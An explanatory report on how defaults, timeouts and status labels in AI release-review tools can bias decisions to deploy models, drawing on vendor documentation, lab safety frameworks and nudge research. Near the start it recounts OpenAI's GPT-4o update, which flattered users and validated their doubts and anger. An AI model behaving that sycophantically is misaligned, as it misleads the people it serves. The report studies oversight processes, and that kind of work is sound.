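# How defaults and interface design in release-review tools affect decisions to deploy AI models

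## What a release review decides and how its tool can affect the result

A release review is the step at which people decide whether an AI model may go into use. They read test results, discuss them and record a decision in software called a review tool. This may be a dashboard, a model registry (a catalogue of a company's model versions and their statuses) or a deployment gate, which blocks a launch until somebody signs off. The model version under review is the candidate. It is fit if the company should release it and unfit otherwise, but nobody knows for certain which it is when the decision is made.

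People make the decision in a release review, but the review tool's designers decide what happens if nobody acts, which figure appears at the top of the screen and how many steps it takes to refuse a release. Researchers in other fields have found that such details change what people choose. The size of this effect in a release review matters because a needless delay wastes time and money, whereas deploying an unfit model can harm many people before anyone withdraws it.

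### One candidate's path

In SageMaker, a commercial service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for building and running models, a team registers a model version, evaluates it and then changes its status. According to AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model*, changing the status to "approved" can start deployment automatically. The team can make that change by hand or write code that makes it when a test score is good enough.

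What happens between registration and approval is harder to see from outside. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of a review that failed. The company was updating GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and the update turned out to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. It combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Staff ran fixed sets of test questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users. Experienced model designers spent time talking to the updated model, and a small number of ChatGPT users received it in an A/B test, a trial that compares two versions on live users.

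Before OpenAI released a model update in April 2025, the test scores looked good and trial users liked the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and no deployment evaluation measured it. OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions were reason enough to hold the update despite the good numbers. It chose to launch, which it later called "the wrong call". The rollout ran over 24 and 25 April, and by Sunday the 27th the problem was clear. Staff changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

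This account shows the kind of decision in which an interface could matter, but it does not cover the software the reviewers used, so it is no evidence that an interface misled them. Scores and user preferences favoured the launch. The evidence against it was a feeling, and behaviour problems of this sort were not yet a formal ground for blocking a launch.

A review can approve, reject, hold or retire a model. Approving a candidate lets it go into use. Rejecting it means deciding that this version should not be released. A hold is a recorded decision not to release the candidate yet, with a reason and a condition for reviewing it again. Retiring a model takes it out of use after release, as OpenAI did with the April update.

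A developer can hold back more than one candidate at a time. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had stopped general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

A hold differs from a pending status, which means only that nobody has decided. AWS lists pending, approved and rejected statuses, but no hold. A doubtful reviewer with those options must either reject the candidate or leave it pending, where it looks like one that nobody has opened. Giving the hold its own status, with separate fields for the reason and the condition, lets everyone who comes later see the doubt. However, reviewers have more to write, and somebody has to revisit the open cases.

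### Who decides at the leading labs

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that twelve AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. Under the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, senior people decide whether to release a model, based on reports that others have compiled.

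Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, internal experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the safety policy, then make the final decision on the risk assessment and the deployment plans that follow from it. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Both must explicitly approve it when the case for going ahead rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the dangers other companies' systems already pose. Risk Reports come out every three to six months, so Anthropic may release a model between reports. It promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public.

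Version 3.4 of the policy, now in force, took effect in July 2026. A revision in February 2026 removed the company's commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, thought this made the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely, but they came to see the revision as a whole more favourably because it obliged the company to explain its decisions. The policy used to imply that a release without adequate safeguards would be held, but now the company's leaders must choose to hold it.

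OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates advice from decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on what a candidate model can do and another on its safeguards. The group can recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release. The framework does not list outright rejection among these options, and it tells the group to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release the model and may do so without the group. The board can reverse that decision.

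OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, sets a firmer rule that OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently. If OpenAI does deploy a model, staff document why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. Later reviewers can check this record when they consider retiring the model. The Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

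Google DeepMind asks its developers for a safety case, an argument that safeguards have reduced a model's severe risks to an acceptable level. An "appropriate corporate governance body" reviews the safety case, and the model goes to general release only if that body approves (Google DeepMind, 2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that a later version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* extended these reviews to large internal rollouts of models above certain capability levels. The current version, 3.1 (Google, 2026), has a new section on governance, which the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls "thin".

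These procedures cover reports, roles and signatures, but the labs' internal review tools are not public, so outsiders cannot check what a reviewer sees first or what the software does with a candidate model that nobody has ruled on. A tool could affect the result both when specialists judge the evidence and when a senior person reads their summary.

### How a tool could bend the decision

A default is the outcome that follows if nobody chooses otherwise. People choose an option more often when it is the default, which is called the default effect. If a review tool releases a candidate model when nobody responds by Friday, more candidates will probably be released than if the tool holds them.

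Status-quo bias is a preference for the existing state or plan that its merits don't fully explain. A launch date can benefit from this bias once it is on everyone's calendar.

Automation bias means accepting a machine's result, or its lack of a warning, without enough checking. For example, a reviewer might see a green summary mark and not open the tests behind it.

Alert fatigue means paying less attention to warnings after seeing many that did not matter. A reviewer who has dismissed forty harmless flags may dismiss the next one without reading it. Dismissing it is still an override, which means going ahead despite a warning, but it involves little judgement.

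### Why the approval rate cannot show bias by itself

A change in the approval rate doesn't by itself show why the rate changed. If approvals rise from 72% to 85% after a lab redesigns its review tool, the new layout may have made reviewers careless, it may be helping them recognise sound candidates they used to reject, or the candidates themselves may have improved.

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes these explanations by describing a reviewer with two quantities. The first is the reviewer's ability to tell fit from unfit candidates, written d' ("d prime"). The second is the evidence threshold, which is how much sign of trouble the reviewer needs before declining to approve. A tool can change either one without changing the other. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found that interfaces that recommended an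 answer shifted people's thresholds, while d' did not differ significantly between designs.

Both quantities follow from two proportions. Let H be the share of unfit candidates that the reviewer declines, and F the share of fit candidates that the reviewer declines by mistake. Z converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve, in standard deviations, so that Z of one half is 0. In the form that Benk and Miller use:

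d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

The second number, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the fit and unfit groups. It is zero at the midpoint and positive when the reviewer needs more evidence than that to raise the alarm, which in a release review means refusing the release. The theory's usual word for a positive value is "conservative", which can mislead here because a reviewer with a positive c approves releases readily.

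In a hypothetical group of 100 candidates, 10 are unfit, and a single score combines all the signs of trouble in each candidate's test results. Scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 among fit candidates and 1.5 among unfit ones, and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The distance between the means, called d', is 1.5. The two groups overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly.

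A reviewer who approves every candidate scoring below 0.75 approves a fit candidate with probability 0.773 and an unfit one with probability 0.227. The reviewer then approves 90 × 0.773 = 69.6 fit candidates and 10 × 0.227 = 2.3 unfit ones, or 71.9 in all. If something about the tool moves the threshold to 1.25, the probabilities become 0.894 and 0.401. Total approvals rise to 84.5, and unfit releases rise from 2.3 to 4.0. The reviewer's ability to tell the two groups apart has not changed (d' is still 1.5), but c has risen from 0 to 0.5.

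The example of a second reviewer shows the problem with approval rates. This reviewer has a d' of 3, perhaps because the tests are better, and a threshold of 1.5, the midpoint.

| Reviewer | d' | Threshold | Fit approved (of 90) | Unfit approved (of 10) | All approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer, before the change | 1.5 | 0.75 | 69.6 | 2.3 | 71.9 |
| First reviewer, after the change | 1.5 | 1.25 | 80.5 | 4.0 | 84.5 |
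| Second reviewer, with better tests | 3.0 | 1.50 | 84.0 | 0.7 | 84.7 |

A manager who saw only the last column could not tell the shifted reviewer from the better-equipped one, although the shifted reviewer releases about six times as many unfit models. The total also depends on the mix of candidates. If 30 of the 100 had been unfit, the first reviewer at the original threshold would have approved 60.9 candidates without any change in judgement.

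Two rates provide information missing from the total. The false-approval rate is the share of unfit candidates that reviewers approve, and in the example it rises from 23 to 40 per cent. The sound-approval rate is the share of fit candidates that they approve, and it rises from 77 to 89 per cent. When both rates rise, the threshold has probably moved. When the sound-approval rate rises and the false-approval rate falls, reviewers have become better at telling fit candidates from unfit ones.

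Whether a higher threshold is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Raising it from 0.75 to 1.25 releases about 10.9 more fit models and 1.7 more unfit ones. This is a net benefit if releasing an unfit model does less than roughly six times the harm of wrongly declining a fit one, and a net harm if it does more. A lab may weigh those harms and settle on either threshold. The objection to a biased tool is that its screen layout can shift the threshold without anyone at the lab having decided to accept that tradeoff.

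OpenAI's remedies after the GPT-4o episode fit this division. Adding sycophancy tests to the deployment process should raise d' because it gives reviewers new evidence. The promise to block launches on qualitative signals, even when A/B results look good, lowers the threshold for blocking, which will delay some harmless updates.

The model is a considerable simplification, since real evidence does not come as a single score, and a candidate that is unfit as it stands may be fit with stronger safeguards. The model also counts both a hold and a rejection as declining to approve, although a mistaken hold is usually easier to undo. The hardest problem is a practical one, because calculating either rate requires knowing which candidates were unfit, and a lab never gets to observe in use the candidates it declines.

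### What stands in for direct evidence

No known published experiment has randomly assigned a lab's release reviewers to different interfaces, for instance by giving half of them a tool that releases a model by default and the other half a tool that holds it by default. Claims about these tools therefore rest on evidence from other settings, some of which resemble a release review more closely than others.

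The closest evidence comes from approval prompts for AI agents. An agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks such as editing files or running commands, and many agents ask a person's permission before they act. As in a release review, the person judges an AI system's behavior, often with some technical knowledge, and uses software with an approve button and a default. But one user answers the prompts alone, and they can come many times a day and may take only seconds each, while a release review is rarer, slower and shared by several people. Fatigue from repeated requests should therefore affect a release review less, unless the review contains a long list of warnings.

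The next comparison is with expert decisions in hospitals. Doctors and pharmacists have long training, are accountable for their decisions, and use software that warns them, recommends treatments and pre-fills orders. Because their errors can kill, the stakes of their decisions are closer to those of releasing a frontier model than the stakes of an ordinary permission prompt are. But a patient often needs some treatment immediately, whereas a developer that delays a model mostly loses time and revenue. Clinicians also learn from the outcomes of many similar cases, and a lab that releases a few major models a year gets much less of that practice.

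Lay choice experiments, in which ordinary people choose between options in a laboratory or online, are the least like a release review. The 290 participants in Benk and Miller's study, for example, did this with word puzzles. Because such experiments assign participants at random, they are good evidence that a feature of the display caused a change in choices. They are a poor guide to how large the change would be among specialists who have weeks to study a candidate and colleagues to contradict them. An effect found among lay participants, clinicians and users of AI agents is a better basis for designing a review tool than a large effect found in only one of those groups.

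## What the tool does when nobody decides

A candidate model can reach its release review and get no decision. The reviewer may be on leave, or two people may each assume that the other is handling it. The outcome then depends on a setting that somebody chose, often long before the candidate existed. Some review tools leave the candidate waiting, some cancel the release, and some deploy the model.

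### What existing tools do

The leading labs keep their tools private, so the nearest public examples are commercial and open-source products. SageMaker, DataRobot and Databricks have approval steps made for AI models. The other products here deploy any kind of software, including AI models.

Most release-review tools block a release until someone approves it. In the SageMaker workflow that AWS documents, a new model version starts with the status PendingManualApproval. AWS mentions no time limit, so a version that nobody reviews keeps that status. In CodePipeline, AWS's service for moving software through testing and release, the release fails if nobody responds within seven days, according to AWS's *Add a manual approval action to a stage*. On GitHub, a service for storing code and running deployments, a team can require a reviewer's approval before software reaches a protected "environment",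 such as the live product. If nobody approves the deployment within 30 days, GitHub normally cancels it.

Argo Rollouts, an open-source tool for updating running software, does the opposite in its "blue-green" mode, which starts the new version next to the old one and then switches users over. According to Argo Rollouts' *BlueGreen Deployment Strategy*, the tool makes the switch as soon as the new copies are running and available, unless the team sets autoPromotionEnabled to false. A team that wants the switch to depend on test results has to add the tests itself. For a language model, this default would confirm that the model can respond but would not check the content of its responses.

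The same product has a "canary" mode, which first sends a small share of traffic to the new version. Argo Rollouts' *Rollout Specification* explains that in this mode, a pause with no stated length lasts until somebody ends it. An engineer who switches modes could therefore unintentionally reverse what happens when nobody acts. GitHub users can make a similar mistake. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes required reviewers and a wait timer, which delays a deployment by up to 30 days. Both stop the release at first, but a timer on its own lets it through when the time is up, even if nobody has looked at it.

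Other tools let the team choose the outcome. Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for building and deploying software, has a manual validation step that rejects a release by default when time runs out. Microsoft's *ManualValidation@1* explains that a team can change "reject" to "resume", and its sample code does so, with a one-day limit. Codefresh, a competing service, lets a team count a timeout as approval, denial or termination. Its manual, *Approval step*, includes one sample that approves after two minutes and another that denies after two hours. Engineers who copy such a sample also adopt its timeout.

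Some teams want silence to count as consent. CloudBees, which sells deployment software, has a support page that explains how to make a process continue after a timeout. On that page, one user asks how to deploy automatically if no stakeholder objects within a week.

DataRobot, a platform for building and running models, lets a deployment make predictions while it is still marked "NEEDS APPROVAL", although its *Model deployment approval workflow* recommends contacting an administrator first. Administrators can also choose an automatic action for changes that nobody reviews, such as cancelling a model replacement after seven days. According to DataRobot's *Deployment approval policies*, deleting a policy applies its automatic action to every change still waiting under it, which can decide several open reviews at once. The software warns the administrator before this happens.

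A deployment that waits a long time for approval can also miss a deadline that nobody chose. CircleCI gives reviewers 90 days to approve a paused deployment (*Time-Limit for Approval/Hold Job*), but the saved files that some deployments need expire after 15 days. If a reviewer approves one of those deployments after the files expire, the job fails.

The table compares the main products. The Databricks entry comes from Databricks' *MLflow 3 deployment jobs*, and the time limits for Azure release approvals come from Microsoft's *ApprovalOptions interface*.

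| Tool | Before a decision | If nobody decides | Who can approve or bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS SageMaker | Pending | Stays pending | Staff, or code that checks a test score |
| AWS CodePipeline | Stopped | Fails after 7 days | People with approval permission |
| GitHub environments with required reviewers | Waiting | Normally cancelled after 30 days | Listed reviewers; administrators can bypass by default |
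| Microsoft Azure DevOps approvals | Paused | Skipped at the time limit; for release approvals, 30 days by default and 365 at most | Named approvers; administrators of the protected resource can bypass |
| Microsoft Azure manual validation | Paused | Rejected by default, or resumed if the team chooses; 30 days at most | Named approvers, or anyone allowed to queue builds if the team names none |
| Argo Rollouts, blue-green mode | New version running beside the old | Goes live when ready | A user can end a pause with a command |
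| Codefresh | Paused for 7 days by default | Approved, denied or terminated, as the team chooses | Any user, unless the team restricts it |
| DataRobot | Flagged, but able to make predictions | Stays flagged unless an administrator has set an automatic action | Chosen reviewers, or administrators if there are none |
| Databricks | First run fails at the approval step | Stays blocked | People with permission to tag the model and manage the job |

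How well a block holds depends on the rules about who can remove it. On GitHub, administrators can bypass an environment's rules unless the team turns this off. According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, the administrator clicks "Start all waiting jobs", selects the environments, writes a comment and presses a button labelled "I understand the consequences, start deploying". In Azure DevOps, the list of checks shows who bypassed one, according to Microsoft's *Define approvals and checks*.

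Microsoft gives urgent fixes as a reason for having a bypass. Withdrawing a harmful model or restoring an earlier version can be just as urgent, but launching a new candidate rarely is. A lab could therefore allow a bypass for restoring an earlier model but not for new releases. A launch would then have to wait if every authorised reviewer were away.

Tools that block a release when nobody responds also differ in what they record. CodePipeline gives a release the status "Failed" whether somebody rejected it or nobody answered. Azure DevOps marks a stage as skipped when an approval times out and as failed when someone rejects it. If a lab's tool records rejections and timeouts the same way, reviewers will look stricter than they are, and the records won't show that some of them are not responding.

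### Why people keep a default

A timeout takes effect only when nobody acts, but a default can also influence people who do act, such as when the decision form opens with "Approve" already selected. *Framing the Default* (Chandrashekar and Fillon, 2024) describes three proposed explanations for the default effect.

One explanation for why people keep defaults is that changing them takes more work. If a tool releases models by default, a reviewer with a vague doubt about a candidate would have to write up the doubt to stop the release, whereas a tool that blocks by default puts the work on the person who wants the launch. If this explanation is right, a quick way to record a hold would weaken a default in favour of release.

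Defaults also work through implied endorsement: people read the default as advice from whoever set it. Chandrashekar and Fillon describe an experiment in which shoppers chose products such as music keyboards. Shoppers who learned that the seller was in financial trouble, and so might not have their interests at heart, were more likely to switch away from the default. Similarly, a reviewer may take a preselected "Approve" for the safety team's opinion when it is a setting that came with the software. A label saying who chose the default and why would correct this mistake, but it would strengthen the default's influence if the reviewer trusted that person.

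The last explanation, the reference point, rests on status-quo bias, the tendency to judge alternatives as changes from the present state. If the screen shows a candidate as "scheduled for release", holding it seems to take something away from the team that built it, but if the screen shows "not released", approving it is the change that needs a reason. Changing the starting status might reduce this effect, while reducing the number of clicks would do little.

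### How large the effect is

In the best-known experiment on defaults, Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and to say whether they would be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate. In a third group, which had to choose without a default, 79% agreed, which shows that the default against donating had moved people far from what most chose when they had to answer.

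Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied an American company that began to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically. Of the employees hired under the new rule, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before it. Many also kept the default contribution rate and investment fund, which few earlier employees had chosen. The company didn't assign employees to the two rules at random, but the gap is large and the employees were making decisions about their own money.

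*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of published experiments. The average effect, which Chandrashekar and Fillon also cite, was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). This is Cohen's d, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations, not the d' that describes a reviewer's skill. By a standard conversion, an effect of this size means that if half of people would choose an option when it is not the default, about 77% would choose it when it is.

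This average may be too high, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish than studies that find nothing, so a summary of published work can exaggerate the effect. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) started the dispute with a larger collection of studies. It reported an average of d = 0.43 for all nudges, which are changes in how choices are presented that leave every option available.

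Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They combined several statistical models of how results go missing, giving more weight to those that best predicted the observed data. For "structure" nudges, which include defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.43. By the conversion above, an effect of 0.12 would raise the share choosing the option from 50% to about 55%, and the interval runs from no change to about 69%.

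Maier and colleagues conclude that no evidence remains that nudges work, but their figures for structure nudges support a weaker conclusion. The data fitted "no effect" and "some effect" about equally well, and they call this evidence undecided. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23 and the data favoured an effect by about three to one. They give no separate estimate for defaults. Chandrashekar and Fillon cite this dispute as showing that default nudges have an average effect no different from zero, which goes further than the reanalysis does.

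Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08 for nudges as a whole. They put more weight on how much the results vary. If publication bias is severe, the average is 0.08, but 95% of the studies' effects would lie within 1.00 of it, so an average near zero could hide some large effects in both directions. They name defaults as one of the few exceptions to their scepticism, but they base this on Jachimowicz and colleagues, so it adds no independent support.

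Field trials are more relevant to a working review tool than surveys are. Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, collected 184 papers reporting randomised trials that measured people's behaviour, with more than two million participants. Interventions that changed how much effort an action took, including defaults, had larger effects than those that appealed to people's inner motivation. The authors warn that publication bias may affect this result too. Their comparison supports effort as an explanation but doesn't separate defaults from other ways of making an action easier.

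The effect of a default also depends on the question people are asked. Chandrashekar and Fillon gave 1,072 American participants two imaginary decisions, one between jobs and one between medicines. Some participants were asked which option they would choose, and others which they would reject. Some had no default, while others read that they already had one of the jobs or were taking one of the medicines.

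Asking people to choose an option rather than reject one affected their preferences in both decisions. Among people asked to choose, 69.1% preferred the job with more holiday, compared with 54.4% of people asked to reject. For the cheaper medicine, the figures were 74.9% and 58.4%. The default had no detectable effect on the choice of medicine. In the job decision, already having the better-paid job made people more likely to keep it, but already having the job with more holiday had no significant effect.

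The paper describes the default effect as weak to non-existent, but in its statistical model, one of the four defaults had about as much effect as the wording of the question. In the job decision, among people asked to choose, the share preferring more holiday falls from about 76% with no default to about 61% when they already have the better-paid job. Changing the question from "choose" to "reject", with no default, lowers it to about 60%. The other three defaults, including the second one in the job decision, had no effect that the study could detect.

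This agrees with an earlier replication, *Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2023), which reproduced Johnson and Goldstein's organ donation result but did not find a default effect in a scenario about agreeing to receive emails. The wording of the question did matter in that scenario. In a review tool, "Do you approve this release?" and "Do you object to this release?" may therefore get different answers even if the default is the same. The size and direction of the difference are hard to predict, because the 2024 study compared two attractive options, whereas a reviewer usually judges one candidate.

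Even when a default changes what people sign up for, they may not follow through. Chandrashekar and Fillon mention a study of preventive health appointments in which people who had opted in were more likely to turn up than people who were given an appointment by default. Likewise, a default approval that a reviewer leaves in place may show less commitment than one the reviewer actively gives. If something goes wrong later, there may be nobody who can explain why the model seemed fit to deploy.

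### Whether experts follow defaults

Prescribing software often fills in part of an order before the doctor signs it, so its use provides some evidence on whether training makes people less influenced by defaults. *Generic Medication Prescription Rates After Health System–Wide Redesign of Default Options Within the Electronic Health Record* (Patel and colleagues, 2016) describes a health system that changed its software to prescribe the generic version of a drug unless the doctor ticked a box. The share of generic prescriptions rose from 75.3% to 98.4%. Most of the doctors probably had no objection to generics, which contain the same active ingredient as the branded drug, so the study shows that experts accept a default when they have little reason to resist it.

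Deciding how many opioid painkillers to prescribe after surgery is harder, since too many can lead to misuse and too few leave the patient in pain. When one group of hospitals lowered its software's default from 30 pills to 12, the median prescription fell from 30 pills to 20 (Chiu et al., 2018, *Association of Lowering Default Pill Counts in Electronic Medical Record Systems With Postoperative Opioid Prescribing*). Many surgeons still prescribed more than the default.

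Both studies compared prescriptions before and after a change, so other events could have contributed to the results. Montoy and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by randomly varying the default number of opioid tablets over time in two emergency departments. Their study, *Association of Default Electronic Medical Record Settings With Health Care Professional Patterns of Opioid Prescribing in Emergency Departments*, covered 4,320 prescriptions by 104 professionals. For each tablet added to the default, the professionals prescribed an average of 0.19 more tablets. At that rate, raising the default by ten tablets would add about two to a typical prescription.

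Expertise therefore seems to reduce the effect without removing it. Release reviewers have more time than prescribers but less practice with similar cases, so the effect on them could be smaller or larger. In all three studies the doctor was completing an order anyway, so the results are evidence about pre-filled answers but not about what happens when no one answers.

### The arithmetic of silence

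A timeout can change which models are released even if it doesn't influence how reviewers decide. Suppose reviewers act on 80% of both fit and unfit candidates, and approve 90% of the fit ones and 25% of the unfit ones they act on. If the tool blocks candidates that nobody acts on, 72% of fit candidates and 20% of unfit ones are released. If it releases them instead, those shares rise to 92% and 40%.

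| Rule | Unfit candidates released | Fit candidates released |
|---|---|---|
| Silence blocks | 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% | 0.8 × 0.90 = 72% |
| Silence releases | 20% + 20% = 40% | 72% + 20% = 92% |

Releasing models when nobody decides doubles the number of unfit models that go out, while blocking them in that case keeps back more than a quarter of the fit ones. If a preselected "Approve" made reviewers approve 35% of the unfit candidates they saw instead of 25%, and the tool still blocked models nobody decided on, the share of unfit candidates released would rise from 20% to 28%. That is less than half the increase caused by releasing models when nobody decides. The dispute over the size of the default effect matters a lot for pre-filled answers but very little for timeouts.

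Whether releasing or blocking unanswered candidates does less harm depends on how many are unfit. If 10 in every 100 are, 20 unanswered candidates will include about 18 fit models and 2 unfit ones. Releasing all 20 is worthwhile only if releasing an unfit model does less than nine times the harm of holding back a fit one. But a blocked candidate can still go out next week, when the reviewer returns. The choice is therefore between one harmful release and nine week-long delays, which favours blocking unless unfit models are very rare or do little damage.

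The calculation also assumes that unanswered candidates are as likely to be unfit as the rest. Reviewers may take longest over the candidates that worry them, which would make the unanswered ones more likely to be unfit. If 5 of the 20 unanswered candidates are unfit, releasing them by default lets out 6.25 of the 10 unfit models on average, five times the 1.25 released if the tool blocks them. Unanswered candidates could also be safer than the rest, if reviewers skip only routine updates that they know to be safe. A lab can find out which is true by reviewing a sample of unanswered candidates afterwards.

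Unanswered candidates can also distort measures of reviewers' skill. The reviewers in the example have a d' of about 1.96 on the candidates they act on. If d' were calculated from the final outcomes instead, it would be 1.42 if the tool blocks unanswered candidates and 1.66 if it releases them, although the reviewers' judgement is the same. A lab should leave unanswered candidates out of this calculation, which it can do only if its tool records them separately.

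The default matters less when reviewers answer more requests. If they act on 95% of candidates, the two rules differ by only 5 percentage points in each column. DataRobot can send reviewers reminders at intervals from 12 hours to seven days, and a tool could also pass the request to a deputy. The default may affect the response rate, because a team that wants to launch has a reason to chase reviewers if an unanswered request blocks the release, but gains nothing by reminding them if the tool releases the model without an answer.

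### When each default is defensible

When no reviewer decides, blocking the release is the better default for a new model with abilities that nobody has tested in wide use. The people an unfit release could harm have no part in the review, and the harm may be impossible to undo. Users can usually keep using an earlier model in the meantime. However, a busy reviewer can delay a fit candidate for weeks. To limit this, the tool can send the request to another reviewer after a few days and keep the candidate pending, instead of recording a rejection that nobody made. This takes more senior people's time and requires a deputy who is qualified to decide.

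If no reviewer responds, releasing a small change to a model already in use can be reasonable, provided that tests cover the likely failures, only a few users receive the change at first, and staff can reverse it quickly. Reviewers should also have confirmed that they received the request, because their silence can't be taken as consent if they never saw it. Even then, teams should be careful about calling a change small, since OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update revised an existing model and passed the tests the company had.

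The case for letting a tool act without a decision is stronger when waiting is dangerous. If a model in use has started to leak private data, a tool could restore the previous version after an hour unless someone objects. This default brings back the version with the longer safety record. Restoring it can still be a mistake, for example if it has a security flaw that the newer version fixed, so the staff who receive the warning need a quick way to stop the change.

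A lab can also leave the final answer blank and require the reviewer to choose approve, reject or hold before closing the form. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment on green energy in which people who knew that it cost more were more likely to be enrolled if they had to make an active choice than if they were enrolled by default. Active choice removes the influence of a pre-filled answer, but it can't make an absent reviewer open the form, so the tool still needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers.

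Approvals given in advance need a rule for when new evidence arrives. Azure DevOps lets an approver sign off now and set a later time for the approval to take effect. If nobody acts after that, the release goes ahead, even if a new test result arrives before the set time. A review tool can prevent this by cancelling the approval whenever the candidate or its evidence changes. Reviewers would then have to approve some candidates twice, including many where the new result made no difference.

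## How a planned launch becomes the status quo

Status-quo bias should make it harder to release a new model. The model already in use has customers and a known record, and nobody has to approve it again. A reviewer with this bias would demand more from a candidate than from the current model, and some models fit for release would never be deployed.

But the same bias can also favour a launch. Weeks before the review, a company may pick a date, reserve computing capacity and tell customers what is coming. If the review tool then opens on "Launch: 12 March, on track", a hold looks like a departure from the status quo, even though no customer has used the model yet.

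### How strong the pull is

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions, such as how to invest an inheritance. Some students chose from a neutral list of options. Others read that one option was already in place, for example that the money was already in a moderately risky company. Most options were more popular when they were the status quo than in the neutral version, and least popular when something else was the status quo. Two equations summarise the pooled results:

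share choosing an option that is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × its neutral share

share choosing it when another option is the status quo = 0.83 × its neutral share

An option that half of people would choose from a neutral list is therefore chosen by 58.5% when it is the status quo and 41.5% when it is the alternative. The gap is 17 percentage points whatever the neutral share. If release reviewers behaved like these students, presenting the launch rather than the current model as the status quo would raise approvals by 17 percentage points on the same evidence. The real figure could be very different, since the students were unpaid and had less than half an hour for the whole questionnaire.

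"Status Quo Bias in Decision Making" also examines decisions with real consequences. In every age group compared, Harvard employees who had joined a health plan before 1980 were two to four times as likely as new enrollees to be in the long-established Blue Cross plan. Only about 3% of employees changed plans in a typical year. Changing could mean giving up a familiar doctor, so some of this loyalty was probably sensible.

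Their airline experiment is closer to a launch plan. Students chose a fleet for one year, then chose again for the next year under a different economic forecast, and switching cost nothing. In the clearest version, 62% of students who started with a bad forecast chose a large fleet, compared with 79% of students who faced the same forecast after first choosing for a good year. A company that plans a launch when early tests look good and then gets worse results is in a similar position. However, only two of the four versions gave statistically significant results, and one showed a weak effect in the opposite direction.

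*Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of the 1988 questions with 627 American participants and found the bias in three. It was strongest in a question about how a highway agency should divide its safety budget. It was weak or absent in a question about a buyer who had ordered a car but did not own it yet. A dealer had told the buyer two days earlier that a car in a certain colour was available, but participants readily asked for another colour.

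Xiao and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. The arrangement was only two days old, the dealer had picked the colour, changing it would cost almost nothing, and people know which colours they like. The study did not vary these features separately, so any of them could be the cause. If they do matter, a launch date entered a few days ago should have little effect on the decision, and a date that the company's leaders chose and announced months ago should have more. The replication also changed only the wording of the questions, so its participants, unlike a launch team, had no earlier choice of their own to defend.

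### What in the tool decides the direction

The status label is the simplest influence. Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel's *Loss Aversion and Status-Quo Label Bias* (2010) studied the effect of calling a policy the status quo by having people rate policies and list their advantages and drawbacks. In a review tool, "on track" is a label of this kind. It is also ambiguous, because a reviewer may take it to mean that the candidate is doing well in tests when it may mean only that the team is on schedule.

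A pre-filled date can act as an anchor, a starting figure that people adjust too little. Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked students to play a water commissioner dividing water between a town and its farmers during a drought. Students gave the town 153,000 acre-feet on average when the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 when the previous figure was 300,000. Similarly, a reviewer who sees 12 March in the date field may ask for another week when the missing tests need a month. An empty field avoids this, but someone then has to estimate how long the tests will take.

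### Harm from acting and harm from not acting

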